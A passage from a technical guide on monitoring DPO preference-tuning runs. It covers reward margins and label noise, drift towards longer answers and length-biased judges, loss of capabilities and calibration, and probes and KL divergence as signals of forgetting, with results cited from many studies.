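The ranking can fluctuate before it settles. In the UltraFeedback runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between early and final chat rankings was 0.08 at step 96, about 20 percent of the way through, and 0.72 at step 144. At step 200 of the main runs, the chat rankings for the two largest models still predicted the final order poorly. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early scores to narrow the set of candidates, not to choose the winner at a fixed step.

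Testing checkpoints takes compute, and evaluation used about 29 percent of the study's 11,849 GPU-hours. Simulated searches that stopped weak runs early did somewhat better than random search when they had enough compute, but the most consistent method trained every run to the end.

Reusing a setting from another run avoids this extra work but often fails. On the chat benchmarks, the same settings tended to work best for the two smallest models, and the three largest were also similar to one another, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Across all benchmarks, the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion-parameter model. Closeness in size doesn't reliably predict whether a setting will transfer either, since the best setting at 0.6 billion parameters worked tolerably well at 8 billion, with a regret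 of 0.29.

Changing the data had a similar effect. The researchers applied the best setting from the Olmo 3 pairs to UltraFeedback. The regret was 0 for the smallest model, 0.25 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.67 at 4 billion, and 1.00 at both 8 and 14 billion, which means that for the two largest models the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other. Rankings also reversed between Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size in two of three comparisons.

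All of these results come from one training run per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Many of the best settings were also at the edge of the grid, so better ones may exist outside it. That would not change the finding that low loss is a poor way to choose among the settings tested.

### What the three figures do detect

Loss and reward margin are clearest at showing that a run isn't learning. If the loss stays at 0.693 and the margin stays at zero, the model still treats the pairs as the reference model does. The learning rate may be too low, or a processing error may have made the two responses in each pair identical. With a very small beta, however, the loss can stay nearly flat even when the model has moved far from the reference. Dividing the margin by beta, or measuring KL, shows whether the model has moved.

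The first gradient can confirm that the run is configured correctly. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, half of beta, so the gradient should be proportional to beta. In Kruzhilov's runs, the ratio of gradient to beta varied by only about 2 percent while beta varied by a factor of 20. A ratio far from the expected value suggests a configuration mistake.

The figures also respond to label errors. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out how. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped, and let $m$ be the reward margin, with the truly better response first. Correct labels push the margin up with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and flipped ones push it down with weight $\beta\sigma(m)$. On average, the push is

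$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(m) = \beta\,\big[1-\varepsilon-\sigma(m)\big].$$

It reaches zero when $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$, which gives a ceiling of

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The reward margin stops at 2.9 with 5 percent of the labels flipped, at 2.2 with 10 percent, and at 1.4 with 20 percent. It has no ceiling when no labels are flipped. If $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of flipped labels, accuracy measured against those same labels can't reliably exceed $1-\varepsilon$ either, because a model that has learned the true preference disagrees with every flipped label.

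Xu and colleagues fitted one constant to a run with clean labels, then tested the theory on real models and reported an error of 8 percent. The prediction assumes that the model can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. Over several epochs, a large model may memorize individual pairs, including the flipped ones, so the ceiling is easier to see on held-out pairs. A low plateau can also come from label smoothing, a common training option that treats each label as slightly uncertain and produces the same ceiling, or from a decaying learning rate, which flattens the curve.

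Reward margin, preference accuracy and validation loss can't be used to detect swapped chosen and rejected columns if the swap affects the whole dataset. The training and held-out pairs then contain the same mistake, so the margin widens and accuracy rises as usual while the model learns to prefer the worse answers. Accuracy below 50 percent on a few dozen human-checked pairs, kept apart from the main data, would expose the error.

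A gap between training and held-out accuracy shows that the model is memorizing pairs rather than learning a preference that generalizes. A loss that jumps far above 0.693 or becomes NaN usually means that the optimizer has become unstable. Both checks are worth running because they take almost no computation, but passing them is weak evidence of health, since models in Li and colleagues' experiments collapsed while their accuracy stayed high.

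### The margin's level, rate and roughness

The size of the margin is a poor stopping rule. In Li and colleagues' long runs, a single token began to absorb the displaced probability at a gap of 13 to 27 nats per token in OLMo-3, but 44 to 59 in OLMo-2. In Llama-2 runs compared at the same gap of 12 to 16 nats, one token had already absorbed 42 to 51 percent of the displaced probability without controls on the offset, compared with 8 to 20 percent with them.

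Comparing runs within one recipe is more informative. Among runs without offset controls, the one with the largest held-out margin usually collapsed. In six Llama-2 runs of equal length, the training gap reached 67 to 87 nats per token without controls and 30 to 37 with them. Nearly all the difference came from lowering the probability of the rejected responses. A margin two or three times that of earlier healthy runs is therefore a reason to read some samples.

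The rate needs a baseline as well, because the margin slows down even in a run with perfect labels. Xu and colleagues show this for a single pair under constant training. If $u=e^{m}$, the DPO weight gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \beta^2\,\frac{u}{1+u} \quad\Rightarrow\quad u+\log u = \beta^2 t + C,$$

where $t$ is training time in suitable units and $C$ is a constant. Once $u$ is large, the margin grows like the logarithm of $t$, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to it. IPO's margin instead approaches a fixed target exponentially. Slowing growth in a DPO run is thus normal, and a complete stop is more informative, since it suggests contradictory labels or a learning rate that has run down.

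A reward margin that keeps growing after accuracy levels off is not in itself a warning. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out lists stopped rising within 300 to 500 steps, while the margin grew to three or four times its value at that point, both in runs that collapsed and in runs that didn't. But the ordering of the pairs doesn't improve as the margin grows further, so an engineer risks little by testing a checkpoint from around when accuracy levelled off.

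The case for roughness as a predictor of quality is weaker still, because it rests on theory rather than measurements of quality. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, so the same run looks almost six times rougher with batches of 4 than with batches of 128. A jagged curve may only reflect small batches. A sudden change in roughness at a constant batch size is more suspicious, but a stretch of unusual data could cause it as easily as damage to the model.

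An engineer may learn more from the spread of margins across pairs than from the roughness of their average. Xu and colleagues show that hard pairs come to dominate the gradient, and that their updates can lower the margins of easy pairs. If ten pairs gain 3 each and five others lose 4 each, the average still rises by about 0.7. Logging the share of held-out pairs whose margin has fallen since the previous checkpoint would reveal such losses, using margins the trainer has already computed.

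## How can a drift towards longer answers be caught?

A standard DPO log doesn't record the length of the model's answers, so an engineer has to sample answers during the run to see whether they are getting longer. In one experiment, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. This growth is driven by preference data in which the chosen responses tend to be longer, and by a reward that is summed over tokens.

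### Longer chosen responses

Preference data often favors long answers because the people or models that label it do. Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's has the same effect, because strong models tend to write more. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT judge had ranked. The gap was at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response.

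Human raters also tend to prefer longer answers. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters preferred the longer one about 73 percent of the time. Some of those choices were probably justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

### The summed reward

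The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token has a larger effect on the reward of a longer response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 nats. A 300-token response gains 6 nats and a 100-token response gains 2. At a beta of 0.1, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.2, so the longer response's reward is 0.4 higher because of length alone. If the longer response is the chosen one, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better; if it is the rejected one, the loss rises to 0.913.

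When log-probabilities fall, as they usually do in DPO, the sign reverses. A drop of 0.02 nats per token lowers the longer response's reward by 0.4 more than the shorter one's. If the longer response was chosen, the margin is −0.4, and DPO gives the pair more weight than a pair of equal lengths. These effects would largely cancel in a dataset with as many long rejected responses as long chosen ones, so summing over tokens matters most when the chosen responses already tend to be longer.

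Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the drift to the DPO loss. They show that the loss's derivative with respect to a response's probability is larger when that probability is small, and long responses have small probabilities. But training changes the model's parameters, and the parameter update gives the chosen and rejected log-probabilities equal weight, so this derivation does not establish a length bias. A simpler explanation is that a longer response contributes more tokens to each update.

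### Answers twice as long as the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) first clearly measured the drift towards longer answers in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and on the TL;DR summaries, with betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model.

The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Models trained with a lower beta wrote longer answers.

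Park and colleagues also followed a two-epoch run on the dialogues at a beta of 0.1. Within the first 10 percent of an epoch, the answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point and did not improve again, while length and KL kept rising. An engineer who sampled answers only at the end of each epoch would have missed the jump in length and the best checkpoint.

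As a remedy, they subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that DPO is meant to maximize. The derivation then goes through as before, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big),$$

where $m$ is the usual reward margin and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a chosen response that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the margin in the loss. The pair's starting weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12 times beta, so the model learns less from it. If the chosen response is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88 times beta.

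The penalty kept answers close to the SFT model's length. At the same beta, it did not significantly change win rates. But low-beta runs with the penalty produced answers about as long as those from runs at a beta of 0.5 without it, and their win rates were higher by close to 20 percent on the dialogues and 15 percent on the summaries.

Stable length is not enough to show that a run is healthy, because a model can over-optimize even when its length is controlled. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty to their summarization runs with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL grew, and they suspect the penalty may have made the decline worse. In Park and colleagues' dialogue run, by contrast, the penalized model improved steadily for two epochs.

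### Losses that correct for length

Liu and colleagues proposed length-desensitized DPO (LD-DPO), which reduces the influence of the extra tokens in the longer response. It counts tokens up to the length of the shorter response in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by a factor between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a factor of 0.5 reduces the longer response's gain from 6 nats to 4, which halves the unearned margin to 0.2.

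They compared it with the length penalty, SimPO (which averages log-probabilities over tokens), and SamPO (which computes both rewards from equal numbers of tokens). The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Average answer length (tokens) | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 393 | 40.2% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 318 | 41.1% |
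| SimPO | 374 | 39.1% |
| SamPO | 368 | 40.8% |
| LD-DPO | 308 | 44.0% |

Liu and colleagues report that LD-DPO's answers are 10 to 40 percent shorter than DPO's across six models, although the individual results range from 6 to 39 percent. LD-DPO's lead in win rate is less certain, because they tried ten values of its factor and list only one setting for each of the other methods.

SimPO averages over tokens, but its answers were still 15 percent longer than the starting model's. Averaging removes the effect of summing over tokens but not the bias in the data. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. After DPO on MultiPref, answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 310 to 378 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SamPO, which gives neither response an advantage for its length, produced even longer answers, at 421 and 383 tokens.

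In the same experiment, the length penalty brought the average lengths back to 311 and 317 tokens, but only after Ferrara and colleagues weakened it. At the published strength of 0.02 per token, the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens and used more Markdown formatting than DPO's. Ferrara and colleagues' own method, BA-DPO, estimates how strongly the annotators favor long answers and accounts for this separately from quality. It removed about half of the growth in length.

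Length-normalized losses remain in use. The November technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a DPO stage that averages the log-ratio over each response, with a beta of 5. The high beta keeps the loss's demand, as Li and colleagues define it, at 1 nat per token. Averaging can still lower quality. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding it to another DPO variant significantly reduced scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

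### Why the likelihood curve misses the drift

Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the log-probability of chosen answers and answer length in their DPO, IPO and hinge-loss runs. The correlation was −0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the 35-billion-parameter one. The likelihood curve therefore can't replace a length check.

The log-probability of a response in the dataset may change very little even when the model's own answers double in length. A model finishes an answer by producing a special end token. If that token had a probability of 1 percent at every position, answers would average 100 tokens, and if it fell to 0.5 percent, they would average 200. For a 100-token response in the dataset, that drop would lower the end token's log-probability by 0.69 nats but raise that of each of the other 99 tokens by about 0.005. The total would fall by only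 0.2 nats, far too little to notice in a sum of −120.

KL is not a substitute either. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL and answer length.

### Measuring length on fixed prompts

The most direct signal is the distribution of answer lengths on a fixed set of prompts, with answers sampled under the same settings before training and at each checkpoint. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a large drift in the average. If lengths have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, as in the chosen dialogue responses, the average over 256 answers has a standard error under 5 tokens. The growth can happen in the first tenth of an epoch, so the first few checkpoints should be close together.

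The median and 90th percentile of answer length are more informative than the average alone. If 95 percent of answers stay at 200 tokens and the other 5 percent repeat themselves until they reach a limit of 2,048, the average rises to 292 but the median stays at 200. In a general drift towards wordiness, the median rises too.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes such runaway answers in models trained to learn new facts. With the paper's own variant of DPO, 3 to 14 percent of answers exceeded 1,000 words. In a sample of 300 of these, 95 percent of the sentences repeated one or two others.

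Whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the data and the prompts. When the chosen responses in that project were short, ordinary DPO produced answers of about 15 words that no longer included reasons. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO lengthened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers from 373 to 437 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 but shortened them from 359 to 321 on MT-Bench. An alarm should therefore have both a lower and an upper limit, and engineers should track different types of prompt separately.

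The share of answers that the token limit cuts off helps to track growth in the longest answers. Once many answers reach the limit, the upper percentiles of length can't rise any further, but this share can keep rising as more answers hit the limit. The share of answers that stop without an end token also helps. It covers mostly the same answers, but also includes those where the software halts generation for another reason, such as when the model starts to write the user's next message.

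Without generating any text, an engineer can log the probability of the end token at the end of held-out chosen responses. If it falls, the model has become more likely to continue where a good answer stops. If it falls from the start of the run, the data pipeline may be truncating long training responses and removing their end tokens.

### Regressing the reward on length

Park and colleagues also tested how well an answer's length predicts its implicit reward. Length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward for answers that the DPO models had written, but little or none of it for the dataset's responses. The rewards in an ordinary training log come from dataset responses, so they don't show this dependence.

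Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression on samples from models of different sizes, fitting

$$\ell(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y) = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error}.$$

Length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more in runs that stayed closer to the reference model. A possible explanation is that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference model.

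A strong relationship between the log-ratio and answer length is hard to interpret on its own. The average log-ratio on a model's own samples is its KL divergence, which adds up over tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, 100-token answers average 10 nats and 300-token answers average 30, even if training gave the model no preference for length. The regression is therefore more useful for comparing runs of the same recipe than as an alarm with a fixed threshold. Checking whether the reward per token also rises with length removes the increase that comes simply from summing over more tokens.

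Ferrara and colleagues use a measure that needs no generated text. They compute preference accuracy on held-out pairs of answers that differ greatly in length, then subtract the accuracy on the remaining pairs. If both the model and the annotators favor longer answers, the model predicts the annotators' choices better when the lengths differ. The gap was 13 percentage points for the smaller DPO model and 9 for the larger one. With the length penalty it was −4 points for both, which suggests that these models had begun to favor shorter answers. Pairs with very different lengths may also be easier to rank for other reasons, so the gap need not be zero in a healthy run.

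### Judges with a length bias

A judge that favors long answers can make the drift look like an improvement. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, collecting new answers between rounds. Without a length penalty, the answers grew to about three times the length of GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. The model still won 57.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, or 45.5 percent after correction for length. Its score on Arena-Hard was 18.1 percent, down from 22.1 percent after one round of DPO.

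In Ferrara and colleagues' tests of the 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model used as the judge also ranked the training methods almost exactly by answer length. The average score rose from 4.9 at 310 tokens for the reference model to 6.7 at 383 tokens for SamPO.

Using human judges reduces the bias towards longer responses but does not remove it. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, measured this bias at 17.3 percent for model judges and 12.9 percent for human judges.

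Some newer judges prefer shorter answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, took two correct answers to each of 500 questions and padded one of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, but all five language-model judges from 2026 penalized them, despite an instruction to ignore length. Padding the better answer often made these judges choose the worse one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar split among reward models on grade-school mathematics. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer 84 percent of the time when it was wordy and 50 percent when it was concise. For a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figures were 56 and 81 percent. Changing the judge between two runs can therefore reverse the direction of the length bias.

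### Useful length and padding

Longer answers are sometimes better. In LD-DPO, ignoring the longer answer's extra tokens entirely gave worse results than giving them partial weight, which suggests that they reflect some real preference. A length-corrected win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long, so it can remove credit for useful detail.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of test pair to distinguish a preference for padding from a preference for added content. One pairs an answer with a copy that has filler added, and the other pairs a complete answer with a copy that has content removed. A good judge should prefer the shorter answer in the first kind and the longer one in the second. Claude and GPT-4o did so, while the other three judges favored length regardless of content. Lukassen and colleagues add that the padding should appear on better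 answers as well as worse ones. If only the worse answers are padded, a judge that dislikes padding looks more accurate than it is.

An engineer can apply the same idea to the tuned model by having another model shorten its answers without removing any content. If a judge that passed both tests rates the shortened versions at least as highly, the extra length was padding. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a more direct method is to compare accuracy before and after the answers grew longer.

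The Olmo 3 team limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses in their chat data to 100 tokens. This filter made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on mathematics benchmarks, but the team's readers almost always preferred the shorter answers. The team trained models with several values of the limit, kept the best checkpoint for each, and chose among them by reading answers and weighing performance against length. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the filter performed better than the one trained without it. The team suspects that shorter answers made better use of the fixed token limit in that stage.

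## Which signals show a loss of capability?

A standard DPO log doesn't directly measure what a model knows or how well it reasons, so an engineer has to test for lost capabilities with questions from outside the preference data. KL divergence is the best indirect sign of how much a model has forgotten, but it doesn't show what the model has forgotten. Small sets of probe questions take little computation, but their results are noisy.

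### Why preferred answers can hide a loss

The default log covers only the preference pairs, so if no pair involves algebra or Swahili, a model can get worse at either without changing any curve in the log.

Forgetting a fact barely changes the training log, even when the fact appears in the preference pairs. Suppose a 200-token chosen response contains one date, and training cuts the probability of the right date from 0.9 to 0.3. That lowers the response's log-probability by 1.1 nats. DPO often lowers the log-probability of a whole response by tens of nats, so the drop from the date would go unnoticed.

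A win rate can also fail to show a loss of capability. On open-ended prompts, a judge rewards relevance, tone and organization, so a wrong date in a well-organized answer may not change the verdict.

Scores on popular benchmarks can also hold steady while other abilities decline. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after further training on legal data. Its scores on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions) rose by less than 1 percent, but its score on tasks in other languages fell by 16.4 percent.

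### How much models forget

Thede and colleagues made the broadest measurement of forgetting after DPO. They tested seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on 28 benchmarks before and after one epoch of training. The table gives relative changes after DPO on a mixture of legal and general preference pairs.

| Ability | Change after DPO |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge, mathematics and code | Little |
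| Reasoning | −1.2% in Llama |
| Tasks in other languages | About −9% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | −1.1% in Qwen, −7.1% in Llama |
| Using software tools | −5.3% in Qwen |

In a comparison with matched training conditions, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the average score by 12.7 percent, while direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered it by 2.7 percent. Applying DPO after SFT restored some of the capability lost during SFT. Larger models did not consistently lose less capability than smaller ones.

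In other projects, losses in mathematics accuracy ranged from large to almost zero. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Results for the two smaller models come from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), and those for the largest come from *RoadMapper* (2026).

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50.5% | 49.6% |
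| Qwen3-32B | 79.8% | 78.1% |

The smallest model lost everything it had gained from SFT, since its base version had scored 36.3 percent. The other two declines could be noise, because a score on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points. The largest model also gained 2.3 points on a programming benchmark.

Set-up choices affect how much a model forgets. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, models learned new facts through continued pretraining and then went through preference tuning, with general preference pairs making up half the preference data. Their scores on six general benchmarks fell slightly, and only about a tenth of that drop came from the preference stage. Longer runs carry more risk. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports some decline in a ten-task average by the fifth epoch, with DPO and SimPO both sensitive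 to beta. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports no consistent loss in two 8-billion-parameter models, but the effects varied by task and model family.

### Lost knowledge and lost expression

A model that fails a test may still know the answers. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and two related methods lowered scores on commonsense questions. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often wrote out the content of an option instead of choosing one, or replied "Sorry, I don't know."

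*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly models stop writing something separately from how quickly they stop understanding it. The researchers trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped writing the other half, but they could still understand those expansions in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training steps.

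The two losses also responded differently to the learning rate. Doubling it halved the time until the model stopped producing the old forms and quartered the time until it stopped understanding them. A bilingual model fine-tuned on one language showed a similar separation. These experiments used supervised training, so the timing may differ under DPO, but they suggest that a drop in multilingual scores soon after tuning starts may be reversible.

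Repeating a failed test with a few worked examples in the prompt helps show whether the model has lost knowledge. If the score recovers, the model still knows the facts but no longer answers in the expected format without examples. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding models added code after their answers to general-knowledge questions, which made the answers hard to extract. Worked examples reduced the problem.

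### Knowing when it is wrong

A model can keep its accuracy and still become worse at recognizing its own mistakes. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) describes a model whose GSM8K accuracy rose from 83.1 to 86.6 percent after DPO. But when asked to check its work, it flagged only 44.7 percent of its errors, down from 67.8 percent. As a result, unflagged wrong answers rose from 5.4 to 7.4 percent of all questions.

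The usual measure of this ability is expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. An engineer sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. If a model is 90 percent confident in every answer but only 70 percent of them are right, the error is 0.20.

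In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 in three public DPO models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions and took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the test needed no long answers.

One explanation for the overconfidence is that DPO pushes the model's preference for the chosen response above the share of people who prefer it, and that this carries over to multiple-choice questions. For example, if 70 percent of raters favor an answer, the model may come to favor it 95 percent of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that DPO fits the probability of a preference rather than the probability of an answer.

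Brief fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with known answers reversed the damage. The three models' calibration error fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, and their accuracy rose slightly. Poor calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge, but it still matters if users rely on the model's confidence.

### Chosen likelihood and factual recall

The chosen log-probability is the only logged quantity with a measured link to factual recall. Shi and colleagues found that models that assigned higher likelihood to the chosen responses did better on factual questions, so the training setting that scores best on style can score worse on facts.

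Part of the link comes from the way the researchers graded the answers. Their word-level score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

When asked where Dakar is, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100 percent. A medium-likelihood model answered correctly in two sentences, placing the city in Senegal, on the Atlantic coast of West Africa. It scored 8.7 percent because only one of its 22 words, not counting articles, matched the expected answer.

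A similar trend appeared when GPT-4o graded the answers to NaturalQuestionsOpen, so the link between chosen likelihood and factual accuracy is not only a matter of wording. But the evidence comes from comparing checkpoints across runs with different losses and settings, so it doesn't show that raising the chosen likelihood restores facts. A falling chosen-likelihood curve is a reason to run a factual test, even if the win rate is still rising.

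### Fourteen probes at thirteen betas

A probe is a short question with fixed right and wrong answers that the model scores without generating text. Pollanen (2026) used probes in *The Viscosity of Logic* to test whether the DPO margin tracks capability. He trained the base versions of Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run trained only an adapter, for 200 steps of four pairs each.

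The 14 probes covered logic (3), arithmetic (3), output format (4), resistance to false claims (2) and negation (2). A probe's score is the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so a positive score counts as correct. The table shows some of the results for Mistral.

| Beta | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +2.81 | +4.44 | 1.4 |
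| 0.001 | −0.65 | +2.34 | −0.62 | 3.1 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | +2.67 | −1.11 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | +0.04 | +2.75 | −0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | +2.67 | −1.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | +2.47 | −1.24 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 betas, the margin had a strong negative correlation with the logic score in LLaMA-2 (−0.91) but only a weak positive one in Mistral (+0.27). An engineer who chose the LLaMA-2 run with the widest margin would have picked one of the worst on logic.

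LLaMA-2's logic score hardly changed across the sweep, so the correlation is less serious than it sounds. A correlation can be strong even when the differences are tiny. Changing the learning rate by a factor of 20 didn't make the score positive at any of the three betas tested.

Mistral's average logic score was positive only at betas of 0.008, 0.01 and 0.012. The individual probes don't support Pollanen's description of this as a sharp transition. Mistral answered one probe correctly at every beta, another at none, and the third only at 0.001, where the average was lowest. It therefore got the most logic probes right at the setting with the worst average, and no answer changed when the average turned positive. Five runs at a beta of 0.006 also had a standard deviation of about 0.13 on logic, not much smaller than the sweep's highest average of 0.16.

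Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at a beta of 0.02. Pollanen's table gives a logic score of −0.02 at that beta, which is indistinguishable from zero, but he calls it strongly negative and concludes that benchmarks can hide damage to reasoning. The arithmetic probes, which are closer to what GSM8K tests, stayed clearly positive at every beta.

The paper also treats a larger beta as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, while in the standard derivation a larger beta holds the model closer to the reference model. If the reported margins include beta, as TRL's do, dividing them by beta gives a gap of about 2,800 nats at the smallest beta and 83 at the largest. In that case, the models trained with small betas moved much further from the reference model, as the standard derivation predicts.

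### Training order and roughness

Pollanen also tested whether early training at a higher beta leaves lasting damage. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, while the other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Probes | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
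| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Logic scores fell in all five seeds, so the difference is probably real. The cause is less clear, because the second group trained for twice as long. Separating the effect of the higher beta from that of more training would require a run of 400 steps at a beta of 0.01.

The same paper proposes the roughness of the margin curve as a screening signal. For a margin $m_t$ at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps,

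$$R = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|m_t-m_{t-1}|.$$

Margins of 1, 3, 2 and 4 at successive steps give a roughness of (2 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.7. In Mistral, roughness peaked at a beta of 0.008 and was 37 percent lower at 0.009, but the final margin was also 32 percent lower, and smaller margins tend to have smaller jumps. With only four pairs per step, much of the roughness comes from chance differences between batches. Pollanen suggests using roughness to find betas worth testing, not to detect damage during a run.

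### KL, weights and gradients as predictors

Several internal measurements could indicate forgetting without any test questions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared many of them in a small image classifier. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each measurement, the table gives the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit.

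| Measurement | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Size of weight changes (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Size of activation changes (two measures) | 52–55% |

The researchers computed KL on inputs from the new task, so measuring it requires no data from the old task. The same relationship held in language models with 3 billion parameters, where KL explained 71 percent of the variation. A model's weights could change a lot without the model forgetting, and some models forgot after only small weight changes.

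The language-model result mostly compares SFT with online reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues included one offline preference method, SimPO, in an experiment on science questions. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT and moved the model further in KL than the online methods did. By contrast, Thede and colleagues found mild forgetting after DPO. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the trained model moves, and the science experiment took its rejected answers from another model, so either difference could explain the gap.

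Forward KL estimates only the total amount of forgetting, so an engineer needs a separate test to find out whether the model has lost a specific capability, such as Swahili or algebra.

Conflict between gradients was a much worse predictor. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then on a second. They measured whether the second stage's gradients opposed those of the first. The gradients were close to perpendicular in every setting, which would suggest that the second stage did not affect the first preference.

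The gradients looked much the same whether the earlier preference weakened or grew stronger. After training for helpfulness and then harmlessness on Anthropic's dialogues, preference accuracy for helpfulness fell from 66.1 to 55.4 percent. On another safety dataset, training for helpfulness after harmlessness raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. Bhandari and colleagues measured only the adapter's gradients, so measuring gradients over all the weights might be more informative.

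### Probes compared with full benchmarks

Scoring a fixed answer takes one pass through the model, so fourteen probes add almost no compute to a run. For GSM8K, the model has to write out a solution to every problem. Thede and colleagues' suite has about 19,300 samples, even after they cut down the larger benchmarks, and they ran it three times per model.

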